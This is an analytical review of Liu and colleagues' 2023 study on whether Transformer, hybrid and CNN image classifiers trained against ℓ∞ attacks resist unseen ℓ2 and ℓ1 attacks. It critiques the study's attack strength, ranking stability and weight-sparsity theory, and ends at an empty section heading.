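# Aishan Liu and colleagues' study of neural network architecture and adversarially robust generalization

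## What question did the study ask, and what had the RobustART benchmark already shown?

*Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023), by Aishan Liu, Shiyu Tang and five coauthors, appeared at CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences. Liu and colleagues studied whether the design of an image classifier trained to resist one kind of attack affects how well it resists other attacks meant to fool it. They trained 20 network designs against a single kind of attack. Networks that use attention, the operation that defines the Transformer, usually resisted the other kinds better than convolutional networks did. Liu and colleagues propose that this is because attention layers make a network sparser, meaning that more of its weights are close to zero.

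Liu, an associate professor at Beihang University in Beijing, contributed equally with Tang and Siyuan Liang. Tang, Liang and colleagues posted an earlier version, *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022), in September of that year. Five of the seven authors had worked on a much larger benchmark of image-model robustness, which Tang, Gong, Wang and colleagues described in *RobustART* (2021) and revised in January 2022. The 2023 study is best read as a narrower and deeper follow-up to that benchmark.

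### Attacks and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. An image changed this way usually looks the same to a person. Given an image x with correct label y and a classifier f, the attacker looks for a change δ within a set B(ε) such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. The attack budget ε is the largest change allowed, and its meaning depends on how one measures the size of a change.

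The study measures the size of an attacker's change to an image with three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the biggest change to any single value in the image, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the absolute changes. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so each image has 3,072 values, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value, but each by only about 3% of its range, which gives a faint haze over the whole picture. An ℓ1 limit of 40 caps only the total, so the attacker can push 40 values from one end of their range to the other and leave the remaining 3,032 alone. An ℓ2 limit of 1.5 allows two such complete changes, or a shift of about 7/255 in every value.

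Liu and colleagues chose these budgets for CIFAR-10, and none of the three contains another. A perturbation that changes every value by the full ℓ∞ limit has an ℓ1 size of about 96, more than twice the ℓ1 budget, and an ℓ2 size of 1.74, just over the ℓ2 budget. Each of the 40 changes in the sparse ℓ1 attack is 32 times the ℓ∞ limit. A model could therefore resist every permitted ℓ∞ attack and still fall to a sparse ℓ1 attack.

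Finding a damaging δ is an optimization problem, and projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to solve it. PGD starts at or near the original image and computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels to find the direction in which a small change increases the loss most. It then takes a step in that direction. If the step lands outside the budget, PGD moves the image back to the nearest point inside. It repeats this cycle some number of times. PGD is a white-box attack, which means it needs the model's weights, while black-box attacks use only the model's outputs.

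PGD can fail to break a vulnerable model for reasons such as a badly chosen step size or uninformative gradients, so accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on true robustness at that budget. Researchers therefore tend to prefer AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, some white-box and some black-box. *RobustBench*, which describes a public leaderboard of robust models, cites a large study that revisited the original evaluations of defences using AutoAttack. In almost all cases, AutoAttack broke more images than the original evaluation had, so the defences' measured robustness was lower.

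### Adversarial training and the two gaps it leaves

The most effective known defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples that an attack generates against it as it learns. The formula for it nests one optimization inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in B(ε) of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

In this formula, L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the permitted change that raises the loss most. E is the average over images and labels drawn from some distribution D. The outer minimum represents the defender, who adjusts the weights θ to lower that average. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum and ordinary training handles the outer minimum, batch by batch. With ten PGD steps per batch, a training run takes roughly eleven times as much computation as a normal one.

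Training falls short of this formula's ideal in two ways. First, nobody has the full distribution D, so the average runs over the training images, and the model may learn to resist attacks on those images while doing much worse on new ones under the same attack. This difference is called the train–test robustness gap. Second, whoever trains the model must fix a norm and a budget for B(ε) beforehand, and a model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks may have little protection against ℓ1 attacks. Accuracy under attack types not used in training is called robustness to unseen attacks.

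The phrase "adversarially robust generalization" can mean generalization from training to test images or robustness to unseen attacks, and the introduction to the 2023 paper mentions both. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that correctly classifies half of the attacked training images and half of the attacked test images under ℓ∞, but only a tenth of the test images under ℓ1, has no train–test gap but poor robustness to unseen attacks. The paper's experiments and theory lean towards different senses. The main measure in the experiments is worst-case robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in the test set, which depends heavily on the unseen norms. The theory uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels, to bound the gap between training and test error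 under one fixed kind of attack.

Other researchers had studied both gaps before 2023. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which extra unlabelled images narrowed the train–test gap, and others which found that increasing robustness to one norm can reduce robustness to another. They found much less work on architecture. One earlier study had varied the depth and width of WideResNet, a single convolutional design, but nobody had adversarially trained a broad range of designs and compared them on unseen attacks.

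### Three ways to process an image

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters over the picture. Each filter computes a weighted sum of a neighbourhood of, say, three by three pixels, using the same weights at every position. A single layer therefore responds only to local detail such as edges and texture, but later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so the network can detect larger shapes. ResNet, the usual CNN baseline, adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, which makes very deep networks trainable.

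Vision Transformers, such as the original ViT, cut a picture into square patches, turn each patch into a vector and relate the patches through attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each patch. How well one patch's query matches another's key determines how much of the second patch's value is added to the first. Any patch can draw on any other from the first layer onwards, and the attention weights depend on the picture, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights to every picture. Hybrids use both convolution and attention. CoAtNet, for instance, uses convolution in its early stages and attention in its later ones.

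The architecture labels are inconsistent, which matters for the paper's main claim. Tang and colleagues sort the 20 models into six CNNs, ten hybrids and four Transformers. Their Transformer group includes MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer, neither of which has any attention (MLP-Mixer mixes patches with learned but fixed weights, and PoolFormer averages neighbours). They class PVTv2 and CoAtNet as hybrids, but the 2023 abstract gives PVT and CoAtNet as its examples of Vision Transformers. So when the paper reports that Transformers beat CNNs, the better-performing networks often contain convolutions too.

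### What RobustART measured

Most earlier benchmarks compared defences. The RobustBench leaderboard, for example, ranks more than 120 models under a few fixed kinds of attack and corruption. *EasyRobust* (2025), a paper on a later toolkit, describes early software packages such as CleverHans and Foolbox as dealing only with adversarial attacks and defences. It places RobustART among the tools that responded to growing worry about natural changes in images. The RobustART team wanted to know how much robustness comes from a network's design and how much from ordinary training choices such as data augmentation.

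The team tested 49 hand-designed architectures and more than 1,200 from neural architecture search, in which a program assembles the network. They also varied more than ten training techniques. They ran all the tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes and the standard large test for image models.

They tested the networks on three kinds of noise. Adversarial noise included PGD in all three norms, AutoAttack, and older methods such as FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. Natural noise included fog, blur and unusually hard photographs. System noise comes from software libraries that decode or resize the same photograph in slightly different ways. A model may therefore receive slightly different pixels if it is deployed with different software from that used in training. Liu's *Selected Publications* includes a 2023 follow-up, SysNoise, on this mismatch between training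 and deployment.

Among models of comparable size trained with aligned settings, the robustness ranking depended on the type of noise. Transformers were the most robust to adversarial noise, followed by MLP-Mixers and then CNNs. For natural and system noise, the order was CNNs, Transformers, then MLP-Mixers. For some lightweight networks, such as EfficientNet and MobileNet, neither a larger model nor more training data improved robustness.

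The adversarial ranking does not establish the 2023 result, because the ranked models were trained normally. They have little defence against a strong attack, and the order in which they fail need not match the order in which they would benefit from adversarial training.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. When Liu and colleagues later used it on CIFAR-10 in place of ordinary training, clean accuracy fell by about eight percentage points for both ResNet (from 95.60% to 87.92%) and ViT (from 86.73% to 78.76%). The RobustART team's reading of this effect changed between versions. In the abstract in *RobustART*'s README, which lists 44 hand-designed architectures instead of 49, adversarial training "largely improves the clean accuracy" of Transformers and MLP-Mixers. The January 2022 abstract keeps the claim about robustness but drops the one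 about clean accuracy.

### What the 2023 paper added and gave up

| | *RobustART* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | 49 hand-designed, over 1,200 from search | 20 hand-designed |
| Adversarial training | one training technique among more than ten | applied to all 20 |
| Images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 and ImageNette; ImageNet for ViT and ResNet only |

| Noise besides attacks | natural and system noise | common corruptions such as fog |

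The largest gain is in the second row. RobustART already included attacks in all three norms, but normal training uses no attacks, so there was no distinction between seen and unseen ones. Liu and colleagues trained all 20 models on ℓ∞ attacks alone, so their ℓ1 and ℓ2 results test whether robustness transfers to unseen attacks. The paper also offers a mathematical explanation of why architectures should differ, which the benchmark had not attempted.

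In exchange, Liu and colleagues dropped RobustART's system noise, searched networks and wide range of training techniques. Most of their evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The likely reason is the amount of computing required, which has since become less of an obstacle. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang and colleagues adversarially trained ViT-g, a very large Vision Transformer, with a web-scale image collection. On ImageNet, they beat the previous records for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 robust accuracy by 11.4, 14.2 and 12.9 points.

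Liu and colleagues also trained every model with the same optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They chose AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and is the usual choice for Transformers, whereas CNNs are traditionally trained with SGD (stochastic gradient descent). Using one optimizer removes an obvious difference between how the Transformers and CNNs were trained, but if AdamW suits Transformers better, part of their lead could come from the training recipe. To address this concern, the supplementary material includes a comparison under optimal settings for the different architectures.

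They also released the weights of their adversarially trained models through the RobustART project's website, where users can also get the benchmark's own models, according to the README. Rerunning the attacks depends on that one site still serving the files, which readers may want to check first.

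## How were the 20 architectures tested, and which generalized best?

Liu and colleagues attacked their 20 adversarially trained networks in three norms, and the hybrid PVTv2 held up best on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The ranking of the other networks varied considerably with the dataset and training details. The ℓ1 results also rest on plain PGD, a weak attack in that norm.

### Training and test attacks

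Liu, Tang and colleagues report in the paper's appendix that they trained each network for 100 passes over the training images, in batches of 128, using the AdamW optimizer. The training attack was ℓ∞ PGD with a budget of 8/255. It took 15 steps of one-tenth of the budget on CIFAR-10 and 20 steps of one-fifteenth of the budget on ImageNette.

CIFAR-10 training also used AutoAugment, a ready-made set of random image changes such as rotations and colour shifts. Strong augmentation can keep adversarial training on ImageNet images from converging, so for ImageNette the team used only random crops, flips and colour changes.

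Liu and colleagues call these settings "aligned", but the learning rate, which scales each weight update, varied. It was 0.001 for all CNNs and 0.00025 for "some of the Transformers", which the supplement does not name. The networks also differed between datasets. Many designs have no official CIFAR-10 version, so the team mainly used unofficial code from GitHub for that dataset. MLP-Mixer has 0.68 million weights on CIFAR-10 and 17.32 million on ImageNette. VGG, an older CNN without ResNet's shortcuts, has 14.72 million and 134.31 million, respectively.

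Liu and colleagues tested each trained network against four attacks: PGD in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, and AutoAttack in ℓ∞. The perturbation budgets for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 were 8/255, 1.5 and 40 on CIFAR-10, and 8/255, 8 and 1,600 on ImageNette. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets are larger on ImageNette because each image has 150,528 values, compared with 3,072 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNette budgets match the highest of three attack levels in *RobustART*'s appendix.

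### How worst-case accuracy works

Liu and colleagues rank the networks by worst-case robust accuracy, which they define as follows:

W(f, 𝒜) = (1/n) Σᵢ min over A in 𝒜 of 1[ f(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ]

Here 𝒜 is the set of four attacks, A(xᵢ) is the attacked version of image i, and 1[·] equals 1 if the classifier still gives the correct label and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an image scores 0 if any attack succeeds, so W cannot exceed the network's accuracy under the most damaging single attack.

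On CIFAR-10, ResNet beats PVTv2 under AutoAttack in ℓ∞, the norm used in training, by 45.40% to 38.18%. But under ℓ1 PGD, ResNet's accuracy falls to 15.90%, while PVTv2's is 46.14%. ResNet's worst-case accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under all four attacks, is 14.32%, because the other attacks cause errors on a few more images. PVTv2's weakest norm is ℓ2, at 35.77%, and its worst-case accuracy is 33.54%.

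All 20 networks follow this pattern on CIFAR-10. Either ℓ2 or ℓ1 PGD lowers accuracy the most, and worst-case accuracy is at most 2.7 points below the accuracy under that attack. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on robustness to the two unseen norms.

The metric also does not count clean accuracy separately, where ResNet leads PVTv2 by 87.92% to 75.99%. *RobustART* used a version of the metric that divides by the number of images classified correctly before the attack. By that measure, ResNet still classifies about 16% of those images correctly under attack and PVTv2 about 44%, so the gap looks even wider. Someone who expects few attacks might still prefer ResNet, which makes about half as many mistakes on ordinary images.

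### The CIFAR-10 ranking

These are the results for eight of the 20 networks after ℓ∞ adversarial training, in per cent:

| Rank | Architecture | Type | Clean | AutoAttack-ℓ∞ | PGD-ℓ2 | PGD-ℓ1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PVTv2 | hybrid | 75.99 | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| 2 | CoAtNet | hybrid | 77.73 | 39.85 | 33.80 | 42.30 | 32.17 |
| 3 | ViT | Transformer | 78.76 | 38.00 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 |
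| 9 | VGG | CNN | 84.30 | 41.66 | 26.78 | 31.48 | 25.32 |
| 10 (tied) | Swin Transformer | Transformer | 80.44 | 41.31 | 26.58 | 30.47 | 25.04 |
| 14 | WideResNet | CNN | 89.54 | 44.13 | 22.55 | 23.68 | 20.88 |
| 18 | ResNet | CNN | 87.92 | 45.40 | 17.52 | 15.90 | 14.32 |
| 20 | CvT | hybrid | 73.76 | 33.67 | 12.75 | 9.25 | 8.76 |

The six CNNs average 17.9% in the worst case, and the other 14 networks average 25.3%. PreActResNet, a ResNet variant, has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of all 20 networks (45.81%) but ranks 16th in the worst case. Liu and colleagues conjecture that CNNs overfit to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, which would explain why they do well in that norm and badly in the others.

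The presence of attention does not cleanly separate the good performers from the bad. VGG beats six networks that contain attention, including Swin Transformer, which restricts attention to small windows of the image. CvT, which uses convolutions to compute the queries, keys and values for its attention layers, comes last. Overfitting to ℓ∞ doesn't seem to explain this, since CvT is also among the weakest under AutoAttack. MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer have no attention and still rank sixth and seventh, above every CNN.

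Liu and colleagues checked whether model size could explain the differences by comparing three pairs of similar size. ViT (9.78 million weights) beats ResNeXt (9.12 million) by 29.24% to 12.18%. ViTAE, a hybrid with 23.18 million, beats ResNet (23.52 million) by 28.13% to 14.32%. MLP-Mixer (0.68 million) beats DenseNet (1.12 million), a CNN, by 27.42% to 19.48%. The small differences in size can't explain gaps this large. But three pairs are a small sample, and VGG breaks this pattern by beating both BoTNet and CvT with fewer weights than either. Overall, size still looks like a minor factor, since WideResNet, by far the largest network at 55.85 million weights, ranks only 14th.

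The team also compared robust accuracy on training and test images. After 100 epochs, WideResNet reached 57.95% on training images and 55.19% on test images. BoTNet, a ResNet with some attention layers, reached 43.79% and 47.64%. Its test accuracy was probably higher because augmentation makes the training images harder. The supplement gives these figures for only two networks, but neither shows much of a gap under the attack used in training. The architectures in this experiment differ mostly in their robustness to unseen attacks.

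### Checks with other training methods and data

Liu and colleagues trained all 20 networks again on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. TRADES minimizes the loss on clean images plus a penalty, here weighted by 6, for how much an attack can change the network's predictions. ResNet's worst-case accuracy rose from 14.32% to 21.62%, and PVTv2's rose from 33.54% to 35.63%. The ranking stayed mostly the same, but the CNNs gained more on average than the other networks, which cut their average deficit from 7.4 points to 3.6.

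On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the team tested only six networks. They ranked in the same order as on CIFAR-10: PVTv2 (18.08%), CoAtNet (17.09%), ViT (14.92%), WideResNet (11.87%), ResNet (8.59%) and CvT (3.42%).

On full ImageNet, Liu and colleagues compared only two networks, both trained with a smaller ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. ViT reached a worst-case accuracy of 24.77%, and ResNet-101, a deeper ResNet, reached 20.08%. This gap of 4.7 points is smaller than the 14.9 points between ViT and ResNet on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to ImageNet's larger size. ImageNette fits that explanation because it has the fewest training images of the three datasets and the widest gap between ViT and ResNet (31.5 points). However, the ImageNet experiment also differed in its training budget, number of classes and networks.

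On ImageNet, ViT is somewhat more robust than ResNet-101 under all four attacks, including AutoAttack in ℓ∞ (28.12% to 25.24%), and its lead in ℓ1 is only 1.5 points. ResNet-101 is more accurate under ℓ1 and ℓ2 PGD than under ℓ∞ PGD. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the CNN is more robust than ViT in the training norm, but its accuracy falls sharply in the others.

For common corruptions such as fog and blur, Liu and colleagues found that CNNs took the top six places on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered ResNet's score on these images from 81.20% to 79.24%, and PVTv2's from 79.84% to 69.12%. The ranking closely follows clean accuracy, so the CNNs may lead simply because adversarial training lowers their accuracy on ordinary images less. Results on ImageNette are mixed, with DenseNet first, followed by BoTNet and CoAtNet, and ResNet well behind.

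### How stable is the ranking?

The table below gives each network's rank among all 20 by worst-case accuracy.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, TRADES | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CoAtNet | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| ViT | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| VGG | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Swin Transformer | 10 (tied) | 10 | 11 |
| WideResNet | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| ResNet | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| CvT | 20 | 20 | 3 |

Rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Across all 20 networks, it is about 0.86 between the two training methods on CIFAR-10, but only about 0.35 between CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, so a design's rank on one dataset only weakly predicts its rank on the other.

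CvT's rank changes the most, from last in all three CIFAR experiments to third on ImageNette, with 48.60%. This is hard to explain by attention alone. The unofficial CIFAR-10 code, or the way CvT handles very small images, could be responsible for the difference. ViT drops from third to 13th, but it may have learned ImageNette poorly, since it also had the lowest accuracy of all 20 networks on that dataset after ordinary training.

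The average advantage over CNNs does carry over to ImageNette, at 38.9% to 23.8%. Much of the gap comes from two CNNs, ResNet at 0.21% and PreActResNet at 2.50%, which both score low because of ℓ1 attacks. The other four CNNs average 35.0%.

WideResNet's robustness depended heavily on the training recipe. In the standard ImageNette experiment, its worst-case accuracy was 42.50%, close to CoAtNet's 43.89%. Liu and colleagues then trained four networks under what they call relatively optimal settings, adding AutoAugment and gradually raising the attack budget and the number of PGD steps over the first 20 epochs to keep training stable. WideResNet's clean accuracy rose from 76.11% to 88.54% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 46.70% to 59.63%. But its accuracy under ℓ1 PGD fell from 46.91% to 5.71%, and its worst-case accuracy fell to 5.68%.

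That drop of almost 37 points, with the architecture unchanged, is nearly twice the gap between PVTv2 and ResNet on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues take the second run as support for their conclusions, and they are partly right, because PVTv2 improved to 56.50% and CoAtNet to 47.94% while both CNNs did very badly, as the overfitting conjecture predicts. WideResNet's good score in the first run may only reflect incomplete training. But the comparison also shows that a CNN's score on unseen attacks can depend more on the training recipe than on the architecture, so tuning each network separately might change the ranking again.

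The tables give one figure per network, with no repeated runs to show how much results vary by chance. *RobustART* had already found Transformers very sensitive to the choice of optimizer, so some variation seems likely. As a rough guide to its size, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports three runs each of several fast adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, AutoAttack accuracy varied by about 0.2 to 0.6 points where training had not collapsed.

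Chance variation on that scale cannot produce a gap of 19 points, but it could easily reverse the order of VGG and Swin Transformer, which are 0.28 points apart. Those runs measured accuracy in the training norm, and accuracy in unseen norms may vary more. The 2023 results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. BoTNet's accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD is 51.29% in the main table but 47.64% at the end of the training log in the supplement.

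### How reliable are the attacks?

Liu and colleagues ran both PGD and AutoAttack for ℓ∞, and on CIFAR-10 AutoAttack lowered every network's accuracy by 7 to 11 points more than PGD did. They used nothing stronger than PGD for ℓ2 and ℓ1, so those accuracy figures are probably too high as well. They do not state how many steps the test attacks took, whereas PGD took 20 steps in *RobustART*.

The problem is worst in ℓ1, and Croce and Hein (2021) explain why in *Mind the Box*. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a permitted change has to respect both that range and the ℓ1 budget. Earlier versions of ℓ1 PGD first brought the change within the budget and then clipped any value that had left the range. If the first step leaves an increase of 0.5 on a pixel value of 0.9, clipping cuts the increase to 0.1 and wastes 0.4 of the budget, which the attack could have used on other values. These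 attacks therefore cannot reach some of the permitted images.

Croce and Hein's attack finds the nearest image that satisfies both limits at once. It also adjusts how many values it changes at each step, while the earlier attack SLIDE always changes a fixed share. Croce and Hein combined their attack with others into an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack and tested 12 CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ1 budget of 12. Even with ten restarts, SLIDE overestimated the models' accuracy by 3 to 11 points.

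Later tests also found plain ℓ1 PGD to be weak. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) scored 102 attack implementations from 0 to 100 by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 PGD in the software package Foolbox scored 55.6, among the five worst in that norm, while the best attack scored 93.2. In ℓ∞, by contrast, a version of PGD was among the top five. Scores also depended on the implementation. Croce and Hein's basic ℓ1 attack scored 90.9 in its original form and about 26 in another package. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) therefore advises researchers to check an attack's implementation before using it to judge a model. Liu and colleagues do not name the ℓ1 implementation they used.

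Liu and colleagues' ℓ1 accuracies look high next to those of Croce and Hein. In Croce and Hein's test, a classifier trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept only 4.9% accuracy at a budget of 12. ResNet kept 15.90% in the 2023 study at a budget of 40, although a larger budget can only help the attacker. Croce and Hein's best model, trained against ℓ1 attacks, kept 60.3% at 12. PVTv2 kept 46.14% at more than three times that budget without being trained on ℓ1 attacks. The networks and training recipes differ, so this comparison alone proves nothing, but I would not be surprised if a stronger attack cut the 2023 figures sharply.

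A weak attack can still produce the right ranking, however. When Croce and Hein replaced SLIDE with their stronger ensemble, only two of the 12 models, adjacent in the ranking, swapped places. PVTv2 also beats ResNet without any ℓ1 results, with 35.77% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD compared with ResNet's 17.52%. A stronger ℓ2 attack would reverse that order only if it lowered PVTv2's accuracy far more than ResNet's. AutoAttack showed no such difference in ℓ∞, where it lowered each model's accuracy by about eight or nine points.

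The 2023 study by Liu and colleagues used ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets about three times as large as those of Croce and Hein, who give 0.5 as the standard ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 and use 12 for ℓ1. If the ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets were small enough, the ℓ∞ attacks would do the most damage and ResNet would beat PVTv2. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that such reversals are common even within one norm. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. They recommend measuring accuracy over a range of budgets, whereas Liu and colleagues used one per norm.

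ℓ∞-trained models do generally lose a lot of accuracy in other norms. Across ten models from RobustBench, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that worst-case accuracy over several norms was 23.5 points below ℓ∞ accuracy on average, with ℓ1 consistently the weakest point in the models it profiles. ResNet fits this pattern, with a drop of 31 points from its AutoAttack accuracy. PVTv2 drops by less than five points, and ℓ1 PGD does it less damage than ℓ2 PGD. Either PVTv2 is unusually robust to sparse changes or the ℓ1 attack failed to find the ones that would fool it. Running the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack on the released weights, at several budgets, would help to tell which.

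## Does weight sparsity explain the difference?

Weight sparsity probably explains little or none of the difference. Liu and colleagues argue that attention layers make a network's weights sparse, and that sparse weights make it generalize better under attack. By their measure, CNNs have the densest weights of the networks they trained on CIFAR-10. But their theorem concerns the gap between robustness on training and test data, whereas the networks differed mainly in robustness to unseen attacks. When they tried to change sparsity through regularization, worst-case accuracy changed by at most about two points.

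### Why sparse weights could help

The argument starts from Rademacher complexity. To compute it for a class of functions F, take n training images and toss a coin to give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in F whose outputs match those labels best, and average its score over many rounds of coin tosses:

R(F) = (1/n) E_σ [ max over f in F of Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class of functions that can match any labelling has complexity 1, and a class with only one function has complexity 0. A class that can fit noise can also fit chance patterns in the training set. By a standard theorem, test error is therefore unlikely to exceed training error by more than a multiple of the complexity plus a term that shrinks as n grows.

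Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out what an ℓ∞ attack adds to this complexity. They began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the d input values by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a class from the sign of the total. The attacker's best move is to shift every value by ε in whichever direction hurts. This lowers the score of the correct class by exactly ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. If the ℓp norm of the weights is at most Θ, the complexity under attack, R(F̂), satisfies

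R(F̂) ≤ R(F) + εΘ d^(1−1/p) / √n

Yin and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches this up to a constant factor, so a better proof could not remove the extra term.

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so the factor d^(1−1/p) is 1 if the limit applies to the ℓ1 norm (p = 1) and about 55 if it applies to the ℓ2 norm (p = 2). The difference arises because weights with a Euclidean length of 1 have an ℓ1 norm of 1 if only one weight is nonzero, but about 55 if all 3,072 are equal in size. For a given length, sparser weights therefore leave an ℓ∞ attacker less to exploit, and this part of the sparsity argument is sound.

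Yin and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 images with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between training and test robustness, while enlarging the images from 196 to 3,136 pixels widened it. The penalty also narrowed the gap for a four-layer network with two convolutional layers.

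### From a linear classifier to a Transformer

Liu and colleagues extend the bound to a simplified Transformer, f(x) = W₁φ(A₁x). Here A₁ is an attention layer, W₁ is the output layer, and φ is a simple activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Their Theorem 1 limits the share of new images that an ℓ∞ attacker can get the network to misclassify. With high probability, it is at most the share of training images on which the correct class fails to win by a safe margin γ, after an allowance for the attack, plus several terms that shrink with n. The term that depends on the attack budget is

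2ε b₁ b₂ / (γ √n)

where b₁ and b₂ limit the ℓ1 norms of the attention layer and the output layer. Halving b₁ halves this term, and d does not appear in it. Liu and colleagues infer that Transformers may generalize better than CNNs because attention makes their weights sparse. They hedge this inference in the body of the paper, but the abstract presents it as something they "revealed".

Yin and colleagues had already proved nearly the same bound for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The terms and constants match, apart from the norms used for some of the layers, and the attention layer replaces the hidden layer's weight matrix. Both proofs rely on a method from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang's *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) for bounding the damage any ℓ∞ attack can do to such a network.

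Raghunathan and colleagues bound how much an attack can increase a wrong class's lead over the correct class. If the attack changes each pixel by at most ε, the increase is at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the lead's gradient within that range. In a network with one hidden layer, the attacked image affects this gradient only through the slopes of the activation function, which for ReLU lie between 0 and 1. They therefore maximize the norm over all slopes in that range, a problem that depends only on the weights. Because this is too hard to solve exactly, they relax it to a semidefinite program, an easier convex problem whose solution gives an upper bound on the damage. On MNIST, they trained a network and certified that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could raise its test error above 35%.

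The step with the slopes does not work for ordinary attention. Attention weights depend on the image, so an attacker who changes the image also changes A₁. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that attention is non-linear, but respond that an "approximate linear layer" can replace it in some cases, citing work on efficient attention.

*Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020), which they cite, uses "linear" to mean that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of patches or words instead of with its square. The layer still computes queries, keys and values from the input and multiplies them together, so its output is not a linear function of the input.

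The difference matters for the bound because standard attention is not Lipschitz, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves. This means that no fixed constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. A bound is still possible for images, because their pixel values have a limited range. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews several bounds that hold within a limited region, and they grow with the size of the input and the length of the sequence. Neither quantity appears explicitly in Liu and colleagues' attack term. A correct theorem for attention might still favour small weights, but it would probably differ from this one.

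### What the bound leaves out

Explaining why Transformers beat CNNs would require a bound for each, but Liu and colleagues derive none for CNNs, and it is not obvious which would be lower. A three-by-three filter over three colour channels reads only 27 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values at a time, so a convolutional layer written as a full matrix is almost all zeros. In *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023) proved Rademacher bounds for networks in which each neuron receives few inputs, including CNNs. These bounds can be orders of magnitude tighter than standard ones based on weight norms. They do not cover attacks, but they show that one kind of sparsity can favour CNNs.

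The theory also concerns the wrong norm, because its bound covers ℓ∞ attacks, while worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends almost entirely on ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) generalizes the linear result to attacks in any norm ℓr. If the weights are limited in the ℓp norm, the dimension factor is the larger of d^(1−1/r−1/p) and 1. This factor is always 1 for ℓ1 attacks, and it is 1 for ℓ2 attacks whenever p is 2 or less. Limiting the ℓ1 norm of the weights instead of the ℓ2 norm therefore removes a factor of 55 for ℓ∞ attacks but doesn't change the factor for ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks.

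For a linear classifier, sparse weights can even be a disadvantage. An ℓ1 attacker does the most damage by using the whole budget on the input value with the largest weight. For the two earlier sets of weights with Euclidean length 1, an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 1 lowers the correct class's score by 1 if one weight is nonzero and the rest are zero, but by only 0.018 if all 3,072 are equal in size. An ℓ2 attack does equal damage to both. Sparsity thus helps a linear classifier against ℓ∞ attacks and hurts it against ℓ1 attacks, but PVTv2 does worse than ResNet under ℓ∞ and much better under ℓ1. Deep networks may behave differently from linear ones, since sparse weights in many layers can combine into a dense gradient. Still, the theory gives no reason to expect sparsity to help against the unseen attacks.

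The train–test gap in the 2023 experiments was also small. Yin and colleagues wanted to explain much larger gaps, such as that of an adversarially trained ResNet with about 96% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and 47% on its test images. WideResNet's gap in the 2023 experiments was under three points, yet its worst-case accuracy was only 20.88%, so closing the gap would leave nearly all of its weakness in place.

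### Do sparser networks resist attacks better?

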